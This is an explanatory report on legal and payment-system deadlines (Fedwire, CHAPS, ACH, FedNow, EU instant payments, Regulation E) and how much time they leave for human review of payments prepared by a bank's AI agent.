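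If the flag does provide reasonable grounds and software sends the customer a proper notice on Monday, the bank could have until Thursday to finish its enquiries, even if no employee looked at the payment before D+1 ended. Someone then has to make those enquiries promptly. Automated screening can therefore gain time for human review, but only for payments with evidence of fraud.

A bank could not hold payments for longer by flagging every order still in its queue at 16:30 on Monday, because those flags would reflect a shortage of reviewers rather than evidence of fraud. Lowering the threshold for suspicion on busy days would be harder to detect, but the FCA expects banks to calibrate their systems to limit the effect on legitimate payments.

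The EU's agreed text deals with automation more directly. According to the Council of the European Union, a bank may suspend or refuse a payment through a solely automated decision only if suitable measures protect the customer's rights and interests. If a bank has objectively justified reasons to suspect fraud but fails to suspend the payment, the customer does not bear the loss unless the customer acted fraudulently, and the bank must prove that it complied. A bank would therefore probably have to cover the loss if it had good reason to flag a payment but released it at the deadline because no reviewer had opened it.

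## Fedwire and CHAPS cut-off times

A payment system's cut-off time usually leaves less time to review a large or urgent payment than the law does. Most such payments in the United States go through Fedwire, and those in sterling go through CHAPS. Companies use these systems to pay suppliers and taxes, and UK solicitors use CHAPS to complete house purchases. If a reviewer approves a house payment even a minute after the cut-off, the buyer may have to wait until the next working day to complete the purchase.

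### How a payment becomes final

Suppose a company tells Bank A to pay a supplier at Bank B $500,000 by Fedwire. Bank A sends an instruction to the Federal Reserve, which takes the money from Bank A's account there and adds it to Bank B's. Bank B then pays the supplier. Fedwire settles each payment separately.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Commentary on Regulation J*, the payment to Bank B is final once the Federal Reserve credits Bank B's account or sends it the payment order, whichever comes first. This normally happens shortly after Bank A sends its instruction. CHAPS works similarly, through accounts at the central bank. The Bank of England's *CHAPS* describes the transfers between banks as irrevocable.

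Many of these payments are smaller than the term "high-value" suggests. The average Fedwire payment in 2024 was $5.4 million, but the median was only about $18,000, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). If a bank with a typical mix of wires required human approval for those above $18,000, about half of them would go to a reviewer.

If Bank A's agent changes a digit in the account number and sends the money to a stranger, the company does not have to pay for the transfer. Bank A has to recover the $500,000 from the stranger under the law of mistake and restitution. The money may reach the stranger even if the payment has the correct name, because US law lets Bank B rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people.

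### The daily timetables

Fedwire is open for 22 hours each business day and CHAPS for 12. Both stop taking customers' payments shortly before they close, but banks can still pay each other after that. The Fedwire times come from the Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Funds Service and National Settlement Service Operating Hours*.

| | Fedwire (US Eastern Time) | CHAPS (UK time) |
|---|---|---|
| Opens | 9:00 p.m. the evening before | 06:00 |
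| Last customer payments | 6:45 p.m. | 17:40 |
| Last bank-to-bank payments | 7:00 p.m. | 18:00 |
| Business days | Monday to Friday, except Federal Reserve holidays | Monday to Friday, except bank holidays in England and Wales |

Fedwire applies its cut-offs to the second. It accepts a customer payment that arrives at 6:45:59 p.m. but rejects one that arrives at 6:46:00. The bank can then queue the rejected payment for the next business day, which opens at 9:00 p.m. A wire that misses the cut-off on Tuesday can therefore settle a little over two hours later, as a Wednesday payment. One that misses it on Friday normally has to wait until Sunday evening.

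Tax payments to the US Treasury have to reach Fedwire by 5:00 p.m. If reviewers review payments in order of arrival, a tax payment could miss its cut-off while they approve wires that have almost two hours left.

Banks also cannot hold all their CHAPS payments for a single review late in the day. They must start sending by 10:00. The Bank of England's *Extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026) also mentions targets at 12:00, 15:00 and 17:00 for how much of the day's business banks have sent. (RTGS, or real-time gross settlement, is the system of central bank accounts in which CHAPS payments settle.)

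A bank can ask for Fedwire to stay open longer, but a review backlog would rarely qualify. Under the Federal Reserve's *Wholesale Services Extension Guidelines*, an extension requires either a failure of the Federal Reserve's equipment or a significant operating problem at a bank or major dealer that would otherwise leave more than $3 billion of payments unsent that day. At the average value in 2024, that is about 556 payments. The Federal Reserve may also refuse a request that arrives less than 15 minutes before the cut-off, so a bank that discovers its backlog at 6:35 p.m. is probably too late to ask.

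The threshold for an extension was $1 billion until the Federal Reserve (2019) raised it, which made extensions harder to get. The same package of changes moved the customer cut-off from 6:00 to 6:45 p.m.

### Why banks close earlier to their customers

Before sending a customer's payment, a bank has to screen it, check that the customer has the money and make sure that its own account at the central bank can cover it. Waiting for a person to approve the payment takes more time. Banks therefore stop accepting orders for same-day payment well before the payment system closes.

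Lead Bank, a US bank, lets customers submit wires through its software at any hour, but its cut-off for same-day wires is 4:00 p.m. Central Time. Fedwire accepts customer payments until 5:45 p.m. Central Time, so the bank has an hour and 45 minutes to process the last orders of the day. If a customer submits a wire at 4:05 p.m., the bank processes it on the next business day.

Smaller banks often have less time to review payments. CHAPS has over 35 direct participants, and several thousand other institutions send payments through them. Those institutions have to submit payments early enough for the direct participant to run its own checks. If the direct participant requires payments by 17:00, the smaller bank's reviewers have to finish before then, even though CHAPS accepts customer payments until 17:40.

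### A payment that reaches the reviewer at 16:50

Suppose a UK house buyer orders a CHAPS payment at 16:30, just before the bank's own cut-off, and the bank promises to send it the same day. The agent's work and the fraud screening take 20 minutes, so the payment reaches the reviewer at 16:50. After approval, the bank needs another 10 minutes to format and send it.

The payment has to be in CHAPS by 17:40, so the reviewer must decide by 17:30. If the check takes five minutes of the 40-minute review window, the payment can wait up to 35 minutes before the reviewer opens it.

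The reviewer has much less time if a mistake has to be corrected. If the reviewer finds a wrong account number, the agent has to repair the payment and the bank has to screen it again, which takes another 20 minutes. A second review takes five minutes and sending the payment takes 10. To get the corrected payment into CHAPS by 17:40, the reviewer has to find the mistake by 17:05, only 15 minutes after the payment arrived. A reviewer who finds it at 17:20 can still stop the payment from going to the wrong person, but the buyer's money will not move that day.

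If the payment misses 17:40, the bank can send it when CHAPS opens at 06:00 on Wednesday. That still meets D+1, because the payment is due by the end of Wednesday, but the bank has broken its promise to pay on Tuesday. The seller may refuse to hand over the keys, and if the seller needs the money to buy another house, that purchase may also fail. What the bank owes the buyer will depend mainly on their contract.

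A bank that measures its reviewers only against D+1 would record this payment as on time. The bank also has to record the promised date to find out whether review is delaying customers' payments.

A reviewer who is still unsure about the payee at 17:29 should usually hold the payment. The bank should then tell the customer at once, so that the buyer and seller can make other arrangements.

### Holding an outgoing wire under US law

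The United States has no equivalent of D+1 for wires. The main law is Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted. The Federal Reserve (2024) includes the text in its own rules, which make it federal law for Fedwire payments by consumers as well as businesses.

Section 4A-106 lets a bank set its own cut-off times, vary them by customer or type of payment, and treat later orders as received when the next business day opens. Unlike the EU and UK rules, it doesn't require a cut-off to be near the end of the day. A US bank could therefore set a noon cut-off for orders that its agent often has to repair and accept simpler orders until 4:00 p.m.

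Unless the customer chooses another date, the bank should send the payment on the day it receives the order, which is called the execution date. This is earlier than D+1 requires, but Section 4A-212 imposes no general duty on the bank to accept the order. An official comment published by the D.C. Council (1992) treats the customer's order as a request. The bank is bound only if it has agreed to accept such orders or a payment system's rules require it to.

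Under section 4A-209, the customer's bank accepts an order by executing it, which means sending its own payment order to carry it out. An order waiting for a reviewer is therefore normally not yet accepted, and the customer can still cancel it if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act on the cancellation. Customers in the EU and the UK generally have no such right.

The right to cancel creates a risk for a bank with a long review queue. If the customer cancels at 3:00 p.m. and a reviewer who has not seen the cancellation releases the wire at 4:00 p.m., the bank has executed a cancelled order and may have to recover the money from the payee. The bank's software should remove cancelled orders from the queue before a reviewer can approve them.

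If the bank decides not to send a payment, it can reject the order by notifying the customer. Under section 4A-210, the bank owes interest if all of the following are true:

1. The customer had enough money in the account on the execution date.
2. The bank did not execute the order.
3. The customer did not receive a notice of rejection that day.
4. The account does not pay interest.

The bank and the customer can agree on the interest rate, or a payment system's rules can set it. Otherwise, the federal funds rate applies, which is the rate at which US banks lend to each other overnight. If that rate were 4%, a $500,000 order would cost the bank about $56 a day in interest.

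An order that the bank has not accepted lapses at the end of the fifth business day after the execution date, and interest stops building up then. If a bank received the $500,000 order on Monday 1 February 2027 and never opened it, the order would lapse at the close of business on Monday 8 February, and the bank would owe seven days' interest, about $389.

If the bank sends the payment late, section 4A-305 requires it to pay interest for the delay to either the payer or the payee. One day's delay would again cost about $56. If the bank had expressly agreed to execute the order and failed to do so, it would also owe the customer's expenses. A customer who loses a house or a contract because of a late wire can claim for that loss only if the bank has expressly agreed to cover it. The agreement must be in writing or, in New York's current wording, "evidenced by a record", according to the New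 York State Senate's *Liability for Late or Improper Execution or Failure to Execute Payment Order*.

Holding a doubtful payment overnight is therefore cheap for a bank under Article 4A too. The bank's commercial losses may be much larger than the interest, because a company whose wires regularly arrive a day late will probably move to another bank. Large customers can also negotiate a contract that makes the bank liable for more.

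Banks should be careful about promising human review in those contracts. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a phone call to confirm each large wire. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss when a thief sends an order in the customer's name. If a reviewer skips the agreed call at 6:40 p.m. to meet the cut-off, the bank may have to refund the money. Skipping an internal check that is not part of the agreement does not carry this risk.

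Sending a payment too early can also be expensive. The official comment gives the example of a customer who orders a payment on 1 April for execution on 15 April. The bank mistakenly sends it at once, and on 3 April the customer realises it does not owe the money. The customer can still cancel, because the bank cannot accept the order before its execution date. The bank has then paid with its own money and must try to recover it from the payee. An agent that misread a date could cause the same loss, so a reviewer should check the date as well as the amount and account number.

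### Incoming wires

A bank has much less freedom to hold a wire that arrives for its customer. Bank B accepts a Fedwire payment automatically when the Federal Reserve credits its account. The official comment states that here "acceptance cannot be prevented". Bank B then owes the money to the supplier, even if its AI agent has put the payment in a queue for human approval.

Under section 4A-404, the money is due on the payment date, normally the day the wire arrives. If the wire arrives after Bank B's own business day has ended, the money is due on the next one. Where both rules apply, Regulation CC takes precedence, and its deadline is the next business day. A routine review must finish by then, though a cautious bank would finish it on the day the wire arrives.

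The penalty for holding an incoming wire can also be heavier. If the supplier demands the money and explains what it will lose without it, Bank B may have to pay for that loss unless it can prove it had a reasonable doubt about the supplier's right to the payment. Evidence of fraud might support such a doubt. The bank could not rely on a shortage of reviewers to show one, and it cannot remove this liability by contract.

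An agent that checks incoming payments may also affect whether the bank can rely on the account number. Under Section 4A-207, the beneficiary's bank can normally credit the account number on a wire without checking the name, unless it knows that the name and number belong to different people. The section does not specify whether a mismatch found by software counts as the bank's knowledge. If it does, a bank whose agent compares every name would need someone to deal with mismatches quickly, while a bank that does not compare them could still rely on the number.

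A transfer between two customers of the same bank follows another rule. If the bank does nothing, it accepts the order when its next business day opens, provided that the payer has enough money. It can still reject the order during the first hour of that day, or of the payer's business day if that starts later. Suppose a payment is due on Tuesday and both the bank and the payer open at 08:00 on Wednesday. If the bank has not rejected the payment by 09:00, it owes the money to the payee.

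Transfers within the bank do not pass through Fedwire, so state law applies. New York has the same rule, according to the New York State Senate's *Acceptance of Payment Order*. A US bank needs to separate these transfers from outgoing wires in its review queue, because it becomes bound to pay an internal transfer that nobody opens, while an unopened outgoing wire eventually lapses.

### Plans for longer hours

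CHAPS will open at 01:30 instead of 06:00 from September 2027, although the Bank of England has yet to confirm the date with the banks involved. Banks can choose whether to send payments in the extra hours, but all direct participants will receive them. In the consultation, 41% of respondents expected to use the early opening. These respondents were mostly direct participants, which together accounted for about 84% of CHAPS payments by value in 2024.

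Reuters' *Bank of England plans Sunday settlements in push towards 24/7 payments* (2026) reports that the Bank of England plans to open CHAPS on Sundays and some bank holidays, but not before 2029. The Bank was still consulting on the proposal at the time, and Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes that it had not made a decision. From 2031 at the earliest, CHAPS could open for 22 hours a day from Sunday to Friday, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE further consults on extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026).

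The Federal Reserve has decided to open Fedwire six days a week, from Sunday to Friday, including weekday public holidays. It expects to start in 2028 or 2029. The daily hours will stay the same, so the Sunday session will start at 9:00 p.m. on Saturday. Banks will again be able to choose whether to take part.

### More time for review or more shifts?

Longer operating hours give a reviewer more time only if the added hours fall between the payment's arrival and the cut-off. Opening CHAPS at 01:30 gives no extra time for a payment that reaches the reviewer at 16:50, because the cut-off is still 17:40. Similarly, a sixth Fedwire day gives no extra time for a payment that arrives on a Tuesday afternoon.

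A later closing time would help, but neither central bank plans to introduce one soon. A few respondents from the western United States asked for Fedwire to close later, since 6:45 p.m. in New York is 3:45 p.m. in California. The Federal Reserve refused because the change would disrupt banks' end-of-day work and delay the next opening. The Bank of England considered a longer evening window for dealing with incidents rather than everyday payments, and 38% of respondents expected to benefit from it. The Bank deferred the idea to its longer-term plans after many respondents questioned whether it was worth the cost.

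Early opening could leave less time for some reviews. Banks can submit CHAPS payments in advance for a later date. From September 2027, those without a specific settlement time will settle at 01:30 if the bank has enough money, even if the bank has chosen not to send other payments that early. A bank that relies on a last check before CHAPS opens will have to finish it four and a half hours earlier, so its reviewers will probably have to do it the evening before.

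Longer hours do reduce the harm of missing a cut-off. A wire that misses Fedwire's Friday close now waits about 50 hours for the Sunday evening opening. With a Sunday session, the wait would fall to about 26 hours. A reviewer could then hold a doubtful payment on Friday with less harm to the customer, if someone is available to finish the review at the weekend and both banks handle wires on Sundays.

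Longer operating hours require more staff. Keeping one reviewer on duty whenever CHAPS is open now takes 60 hours a week, or 1.5 employees working 40 hours each. The 01:30 opening raises this to 82.5 hours, or about two employees. For Fedwire, the weekly total will rise from 110 hours to 132, or from 2.75 employees to 3.3, before allowing for holidays and illness. An agent can prepare payments all night without extra shifts, but with blocking review the bank can send them only when a reviewer is on duty.

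Staffing was the most common concern in the 145 letters the Federal Reserve received about its original proposal to open Fedwire every day of the year. Small banks expected the greatest difficulty because they often process wires by hand. Some respondents also pointed out that fraud tends to be worse at weekends and on holidays, when banks have fewer people to watch for it.

Sunday opening could also bring legal deadlines forward. In the UK, a bank that sends CHAPS payments on Sundays might have to count Sunday as a business day for those payments. An order received on Friday would then be due by the end of Sunday instead of Monday. A US bank that treats Sunday as a business day for wires would have to execute or reject a Sunday order that day to avoid owing interest. US banks can choose not to treat Sunday as a business day, but many small banks told the Federal Reserve that competition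 from large banks might force them to open.

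## ACH windows and instant payments

US companies pay wages, refunds and invoices in batches through the ACH network, so one late approval can delay hundreds of payments. Instant payment systems handle payments one at a time and finish within seconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve a payment once the process has started.

### How a batch moves through ACH

Suppose a company asks Bank A to pay 400 employees. Bank A, the sending bank (ODFI), creates an instruction, called an entry, for each employee. It groups the entries into a batch and sends it in a file to an ACH operator, either the Federal Reserve or The Clearing House, which is owned by large banks. The operator sorts the entries, passes them to the employees' banks (RDFIs) and settles with all the banks at a fixed time. An entry can be a credit, which puts money into the receiving account, or a debit, which takes money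 out, as with a monthly bill.

The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedACH Processing Schedule* gives six deadlines a day, all in US Eastern Time.

| File must arrive by | Receiving banks get their entries by about | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 a.m. | Noon | 1:00 p.m. the same day |
| 2:45 p.m. | 4:00 p.m. | 5:00 p.m. the same day |
| 4:45 p.m. | 5:30 p.m. | 6:00 p.m. the same day |
| 8:00 p.m. (not Fridays) | 10:00 p.m. | 8:30 a.m. on the next banking day |
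| 10:45 p.m. | 11:30 p.m. | 8:30 a.m. on the next banking day |
| 2:15 a.m. | 6:00 a.m. | 8:30 a.m. that morning, if it is a banking day |

Entries that arrive by one of the first three deadlines can settle the same day, unless they carry a future date or are international payments. Each same-day entry is limited to $1 million, but a file can total more, so a $5 million payroll qualifies if no single payment exceeds $1 million. The limit will rise to $10 million on 17 September 2027, according to Nacha's *Increasing the Same Day ACH Dollar Limit to $10 Million*. Reviewers will still have only a few hours, or minutes, to catch mistakes in entries up to ten times as large.

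Businesses are using these windows more. The network carried 470.4 million same-day payments between July and September 2026, an increase of 36.7%, according to PYMNTS's *Same Day ACH Volume Jumps 37%* (2026). That is about 7 million per banking day.

As with wires, banks set earlier cut-offs for their customers. Lead Bank's cut-offs for same-day ACH payments are 10:00 a.m., 2:15 p.m. and 3:00 p.m. Eastern Time. This leaves it 30 minutes before each of the first two network deadlines and an hour and 45 minutes before the last. If a bank with these cut-offs needed an hour to review a file, it would have to move the first two cut-offs earlier or offer customers only the last window.

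### A file that is ready at 4:40 p.m.

Suppose Bank A's agent finishes the payroll file at 4:40 p.m. on Tuesday 2 February 2027, and sending it takes one minute. If the bank sends the file at once, it arrives at 4:41 p.m. and settles at 6:00 p.m. If the bank holds it for ten minutes so that a person can approve it, the file arrives at 4:51 p.m., six minutes after the 4:45 p.m. deadline. It then settles at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday, 14 and a half hours later than it would have without the review.

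Sending the file took one of the five minutes before the deadline. That left four minutes for review, or 0.6 seconds for each of the 400 entries. A reviewer could compare the total with last month's payroll and look at any entry the agent had changed, but could not check the file line by line.

The operator must have the whole file by the deadline. If the deadline is 4:45 p.m., a file whose transmission starts at 4:44 p.m. and ends at 4:46 p.m. misses it. Processing time after the review therefore grows with file size, and a bank should measure it on its largest payrolls.

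Once the file has missed the 4:45 p.m. deadline, the reviewers no longer need to hurry, because any file that arrives by 2:15 a.m. settles at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday. If two reviewers stay until 8:00 p.m., they can spend three hours on the file without delaying it further. If the bank instead approves the file at 4:52 p.m. without a proper check, the payroll is still late.

Missing the last window on a Friday causes a much longer delay. The file settles on Monday at 8:30 a.m., 62 and a half hours after it would have settled on Friday evening. The reviewers can use part of the weekend, since a file that arrives by 8:00 p.m. on Sunday also settles on Monday morning.

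If the reviewers miss the 2:15 a.m. deadline too, the bank can still use Wednesday's same-day windows. The Federal Reserve Banks' *Same Day ACH Sample Scenarios* include a batch dated 30 March that a bank sends at 9:30 a.m. on 5 April. Despite the old date, the operator treats it as a same-day batch, settles it at 1:00 p.m. and charges the same-day fee. Same-day treatment helps a bank that is catching up, but if an agent enters a past date by mistake, the money could move hours earlier than the reviewers expected.

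A company can avoid running this close to the deadline by submitting its payroll a day or two ahead. The deadline is tight for payments that customers want settled on the day they order them.

### How one entry can hold up a file

Suppose the agent changes one employee's account number at 4:20 p.m. and marks the entry for human approval. The reviewer phones the company, but nobody answers. If the bank approves files as a unit, it holds all 400 employees' pay until the reviewer reaches the company.

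Even when doubtful entries are rare, a large file can easily contain one. If one entry in 500 needs a person's decision, and these cases occur independently, the chance that a file of 400 entries contains at least one is 1 − (499/500)^400, or about 55%. If the bank approves each file only as a whole, more than half of such payrolls would be held for a reviewer.

The bank can avoid this by splitting the file. It sends 399 entries by 4:45 p.m., and those employees' wages settle on Tuesday evening. It puts the doubtful entry in a second file, which settles at 8:30 a.m. on Wednesday if the reviewer reaches the company at 7:00 p.m.

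When a bank splits an ACH file, its software has to recalculate the counts and totals in each new file so that they match the contents. Many payroll files also contain a debit that collects the money from the employer. Holding one employee's $2,500 payment reduces the credits in the first file from $1,000,000 to $997,500, and the debit has to fall by the same amount. The bank must also make sure that the held entry appears in only one of the two files, or the employee will be paid twice. Software can do this routinely, but only if the bank has built it in advance and records approval for each entry instead of for the whole file.

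Even an unsplit file can settle in two parts. The Federal Reserve Banks describe a file with one debit of $1,025,500 and many smaller credits that add up to the same amount. The credits settle at 6:00 p.m., but the debit is over the $1 million limit and settles at 8:30 a.m. the next day. The sending bank therefore pays out more than $1 million the evening before it collects the money. A reviewer who sees only that the file balances would miss this risk.

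### Incoming credits and the 9:00 a.m. deadline

Since 18 September 2026, Nacha's *Funds Availability Requirements for Non-Same Day Credit Entries* has required the receiving bank to make every credit that is not a same-day entry available to its customer by 9:00 a.m. local time on the settlement date. Before then, this deadline applied only to credits that the bank had received by 5:00 p.m. on the previous banking day.

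The change matters most for the last overnight file, which the operator aims to deliver by 6:00 a.m. Eastern Time. A bank in New York then has three hours to process those credits before the 9:00 a.m. local deadline. A bank in Los Angeles has six, because the file arrives there at 3:00 a.m. local time. In either city, reviewers who start work at 8:00 a.m. have one hour.

A bank whose agent sorts incoming credits therefore can't routinely require human approval before crediting them, unless it has staff working in the early morning. It has to credit them by default and hold back only those that fall under the exemption for suspicious credits. According to Nacha's *Minor Topics Rule Change*, banks in Guam and nearby time zones have more time because some files reach them after 9:00 a.m. on the settlement date.

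### Returning a payment

A receiving bank returns an entry when, for example, the account is closed or has too little money to cover a debit. The return must normally settle by the opening of business on the second banking day after the original settlement. In the Federal Reserve Banks' example, an entry settles at 8:30 a.m. on 5 April. The bank can return it by 4:45 p.m. the same day, or wait and send the return by 2:15 a.m. on 7 April.

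That gives the bank 41 hours and 45 minutes. Reviewers who work from 9:00 to 17:00 are at work for 16 of those hours. If an agent proposes which debits to return, a person can usually approve each proposal in time unless the queue is too long. A bank that misses the deadline for a debit its customer cannot cover generally must bear the cost or recover the money from the customer.

The ACH rules give banks much longer, about 60 days from settlement, to return a debit that a consumer says they did not authorise. A separate federal law sets the bank's duties to the consumer in such a dispute and has its own deadlines.

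### What a reversal can recover

Unlike Fedwire, ACH lets the sending bank or its customer send a second entry, called a reversal, to undo an entry that was wrong. The reversal of a credit is a debit from the account that received the money.

A bank can reverse a mistaken ACH batch on the same day. In one of the Federal Reserve Banks' scenarios, a bank sends a batch of credits by mistake before 10:30 a.m., and it settles at 1:00 p.m. The bank sends reversals before 4:45 p.m., and they settle at 6:00 p.m. A human reviewer would have had three hours and 45 minutes after the batch settled to find the mistake and send same-day reversals. The $1 million limit also applies to same-day reversals, so a mistaken entry above it takes until the next morning to reverse.

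According to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024), the sender of an ACH payment can reverse it only for specific kinds of error, such as a duplicate, and must do so within five banking days of settlement. A file of reversals must be accompanied by a correcting file unless the original file was a duplicate. A customer's failure to provide the money does not count as an error, so a bank that pays out a company's wages and then finds the company's account empty cannot take the wages back from the employees. The receiving bank does not have to process a reversal, and may return it if the recipient's account has too little money.

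Suppose Bank A's agent sends the $1 million payroll twice, and 20 of the 400 employees spend the extra $2,500 before the reversals arrive. If their banks return those reversals, $50,000 is still missing. The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) explains that the sender may retry a returned reversal if the retry reaches the receiving bank within the five banking days. The sender must also make a reasonable attempt to notify the recipient no later than the day the reversal settles. Because its agent caused the duplicate, Bank A would probably have to bear any unrecovered loss.

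Reversals work least well against fraud. If the agent pays a fraudulent invoice exactly as written, the entry contains none of the errors that permit a reversal, and a thief would empty the account quickly anyway. The sending bank can instead ask the receiving bank to return the money. Under the rule quoted in Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024), the receiving bank may refuse, but since 1 April 2025 it has had to report its decision or the status of the request within ten banking days.

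Review after execution is more useful for ACH than for wires, especially if it happens within hours. It protects the bank well against duplicated payrolls and mistyped amounts sent to honest recipients. The bank still has good reason to require human approval before sending an entry to a new payee whose details the agent has just changed.

### Time limits in instant payment systems

Instant payment systems run day and night, including weekends. Their time limits are too short for any human decision, but the limits don't all start at the same point.

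| System | Time limit | When the time starts |
|---|---|---|
| Instant credit transfers in euro | 10 seconds | When the payer's bank receives the order |
| RTP (United States) | 15 seconds | After the payer's bank starts the payment in the system |
| FedNow (United States) | 20 seconds | At the time stamp in the payer's bank's message |
| Faster Payments (UK) | Usually seconds, at most about two hours | After the payer's bank sends the payment |

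The Clearing House runs RTP, and the Federal Reserve runs FedNow. My CU Services' *Instant Payments* gives the RTP figure, and the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) gives the 20-second figure for FedNow. Both systems accept payments of up to $10 million, so a single payment can be far larger than a typical wire.

A FedNow payment passes through four steps:

1. The payer's bank sends a message with a time stamp, which starts the 20 seconds.
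2. FedNow checks the message and passes it to the payee's bank, if enough time is left for that bank to answer.
3. The payee's bank accepts the payment, rejects it or accepts it without posting it to the payee's account.
4. If the bank has accepted in either form, FedNow moves the money between the two banks' accounts, and the payment is final.

Under the Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2025), the payee's bank reserves between one and five seconds to respond to an instant payment, so only software can respond in time.

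If the time runs out before settlement, FedNow rejects the payment, no money moves, and the bank has to send it again. A late ACH file instead settles in the next available window. An agent that resends instant payments automatically could pay twice if the first attempt had settled. The Federal Reserve Banks tell the sending bank to wait at least 25 seconds from the time stamp before asking what happened to a payment. A bank should build that wait into the agent's software rather than leave it to the agent's judgement.

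### Accepting a payment without posting it

The payee's bank can gain some time for human review by giving FedNow's third possible answer, "accept without posting." It then receives the money from the payer's bank, but the payee cannot yet spend it. The bank must credit the payee or return the money by midnight Eastern Time at the end of the next weekday that is not a holiday. If it is still concerned by then and the law might forbid both crediting and returning the money, it must report the payment as pending.

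Reviewers who work from 9:00 a.m. to 5:00 p.m. have 16 working hours, across Wednesday and Thursday, to review a payment that arrives at 9:00 a.m. on a Wednesday. A payment that arrives at 11:59 p.m. that day has the same deadline but leaves them only Thursday's eight hours.

Regulation J, the Federal Reserve's rule for the service, allows a bank to use this option only if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the payee is not entitled or permitted to receive the money. The official commentary in eCFR's *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service* (2022) gives possible sanctions violations and fraud as examples. A bank policy requiring a person to review large credits would not by itself justify accepting every payment above $50,000 without posting it.

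Without such a reason, the bank must credit the payee immediately after accepting the payment. In the commentary's example, a bank that accepts a payment at 10:00 a.m. and makes the money available at 5:00 p.m. has broken Regulation J, even though it has met the next-business-day deadline in Regulation CC. The payee cannot sue under this Regulation J provision because only the Federal Reserve Banks can enforce it.

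RTP also lets the payee's bank accept a payment without posting it. The EU's instant payment rule has no general equivalent to this option, because the money must be in the payee's account within ten seconds.

### The EU's ten-second rule

Regulation (EU) 2024/886 made instant payments in euro a standard service. Banks in the euro area have had to receive them since January 2025 and send them since October 2025. Banks in other member states must be able to receive them from January 2027 and send them from July 2027.

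The ten seconds start when the payer's bank receives the order, at any hour of any day. Within that time, the payee's bank must make the money available and confirm this to the payer's bank. If the confirmation does not arrive, the payer's bank must immediately restore the payer's account. These payments have no cut-off times, so a bank cannot gain review time by treating a late order as the next day's.

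A company can also submit many instant payments in one package. The ten seconds for each payment then start when the bank has separated it from the package. The bank must start separating the payments immediately and finish as soon as possible, so it cannot hold the package for a person to review first.

The regulation also changed how banks check for sanctions. A bank that compares the names in every payment with a sanctions list gets many false matches, because innocent people share names with people on the list. An employee then has to decide whether "Ivan Petrov" is the sanctioned Ivan Petrov, which takes minutes at best. With a ten-second limit, the bank would have to reject every payment that produced a match.

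The EU therefore requires each bank to check its own customers against the EU's lists of people and firms whose assets are frozen, at least once every calendar day and immediately after new sanctions take effect. While carrying out an instant payment, the two banks may not screen the payer or the payee against those lists again. A second check would add little, because each bank has already checked its own customer.

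This lets a person approve an agent's conclusions about possible matches among a bank's customers without the ten-second limit, although the bank must freeze the money without delay if it confirms a match. American banks can still screen individual FedNow payments, and they can accept a payment without posting it, which gives them time to investigate a match after the money has moved between the banks.

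### Where a person can still review an instant payment

In the EU, a person can only review an instant payment before the bank receives the order, for example while it is still an unsubmitted draft. Review is easier when the bank itself starts the payment. If an agent proposes to refund a customer by instant payment, the bank can have someone approve the refund before the ten-second limit starts to run. For a future-dated order, the limit starts at the agreed time, which may leave days for review.

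The US systems leave more time for human review. FedNow's 20-second limit starts with the bank's own message, not the customer's order, so a bank could hold the order for a reviewer and create the message afterwards. FedNow does not accept future-dated payments, so the bank would have to keep the order in its own system until then. Under the wire rules in Article 4A, it would still be expected to send the payment that day. A UK bank can similarly hold an order before sending it through Faster Payments, since no UK law requires payment within seconds and the legal deadline is D+1. In both countries the main obstacle is commercial, because a customer who chose an instant payment at a shop counter will not wait 40 minutes for a reviewer.

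Software can also reject a payment. FedNow lets banks list accounts they refuse to deal with and limit the size of each payment they send. The default limit is $100,000, and a bank can raise it to $10 million. A bank that wants a person to approve every payment above $100,000 could keep the default and ask customers to send larger amounts by Fedwire or ACH. FedNow can also reject payments once an account's total passes a threshold. In the 2025 procedures, the default threshold was $1 million in any 24 hours for consumers and $10 million for businesses.

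Automatic rejection will stop some legitimate payments, although the customer can try again or pay another way. An EU bank has less freedom to reject payments automatically because it must execute valid orders. Its future powers over suspicious payments will not apply when the only problem is a shortage of reviewers.

Otherwise, the person reviews the payment after it is final. The payer's bank can then ask for the money back. The Federal Reserve Banks recommend asking within 60 days of settlement, with no limit for fraud cases. They ask the payee's bank to respond by midnight on the next business day and to finish any investigation within ten business days. The payee's bank can refuse, and FedNow has no equivalent of the ACH reversal, which the payer's bank can start by itself.

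The timing of these later reviews matters because instant payments continue after the reviewers go home. Suppose an agent that sends 20 instant payments an hour starts using a wrong account number at 6:00 p.m. on Friday. By the time the first reviewer arrives at 9:00 a.m. on Monday, it has made 1,260 wrong payments. Keeping one reviewer on duty at all times would take at least 4.2 full-time employees. Capping the total the agent can send while nobody is at work is cheaper. A $50,000 cap would limit the bank's weekend loss to that amount, but legitimate payments that would exceed the cap would have to wait until Monday.

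## Regulation E deadlines for disputed transfers

When a US consumer disputes an electronic transfer, the bank has ten business days to decide whether the customer is right. It can take 45 calendar days, and in some cases 90, if it first puts the disputed money back in the account. These limits come from Regulation E, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978.

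Regulation E protects accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes. It covers debit card payments, ATM withdrawals, ACH debits and payments between individuals through an app. A company that disputes a transfer must rely mainly on its contract with the bank and on other laws.

### What starts the clock

The ten days start when the bank receives a notice of error. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.11 Procedures for resolving errors*, the notice must reach the bank within 60 days after the bank sends the statement that first shows the transfer. The notice must let the bank identify the customer and the account, explain why the customer believes there is an error and, as far as possible, give the error's type, date and amount.

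A customer can dispute a transfer by phone. The bank may ask for written confirmation, but it must start investigating promptly after the call, without waiting for the confirmation. If the bank requires written confirmation and does not receive it within ten business days of the call, it can take the longer period to investigate without crediting the account.

An agent that sorts customers' messages can delay a dispute by days if it misfiles one. "Did my rent payment go out?" is a routine question, but "I don't recognise this $600 payment" is probably a notice of error. If the agent files the second message as a general enquiry, the ten days still run but nobody opens a dispute. A bank may require customers to report errors to a particular phone number or address, but it needs reasonable procedures for redirecting people who use another channel.

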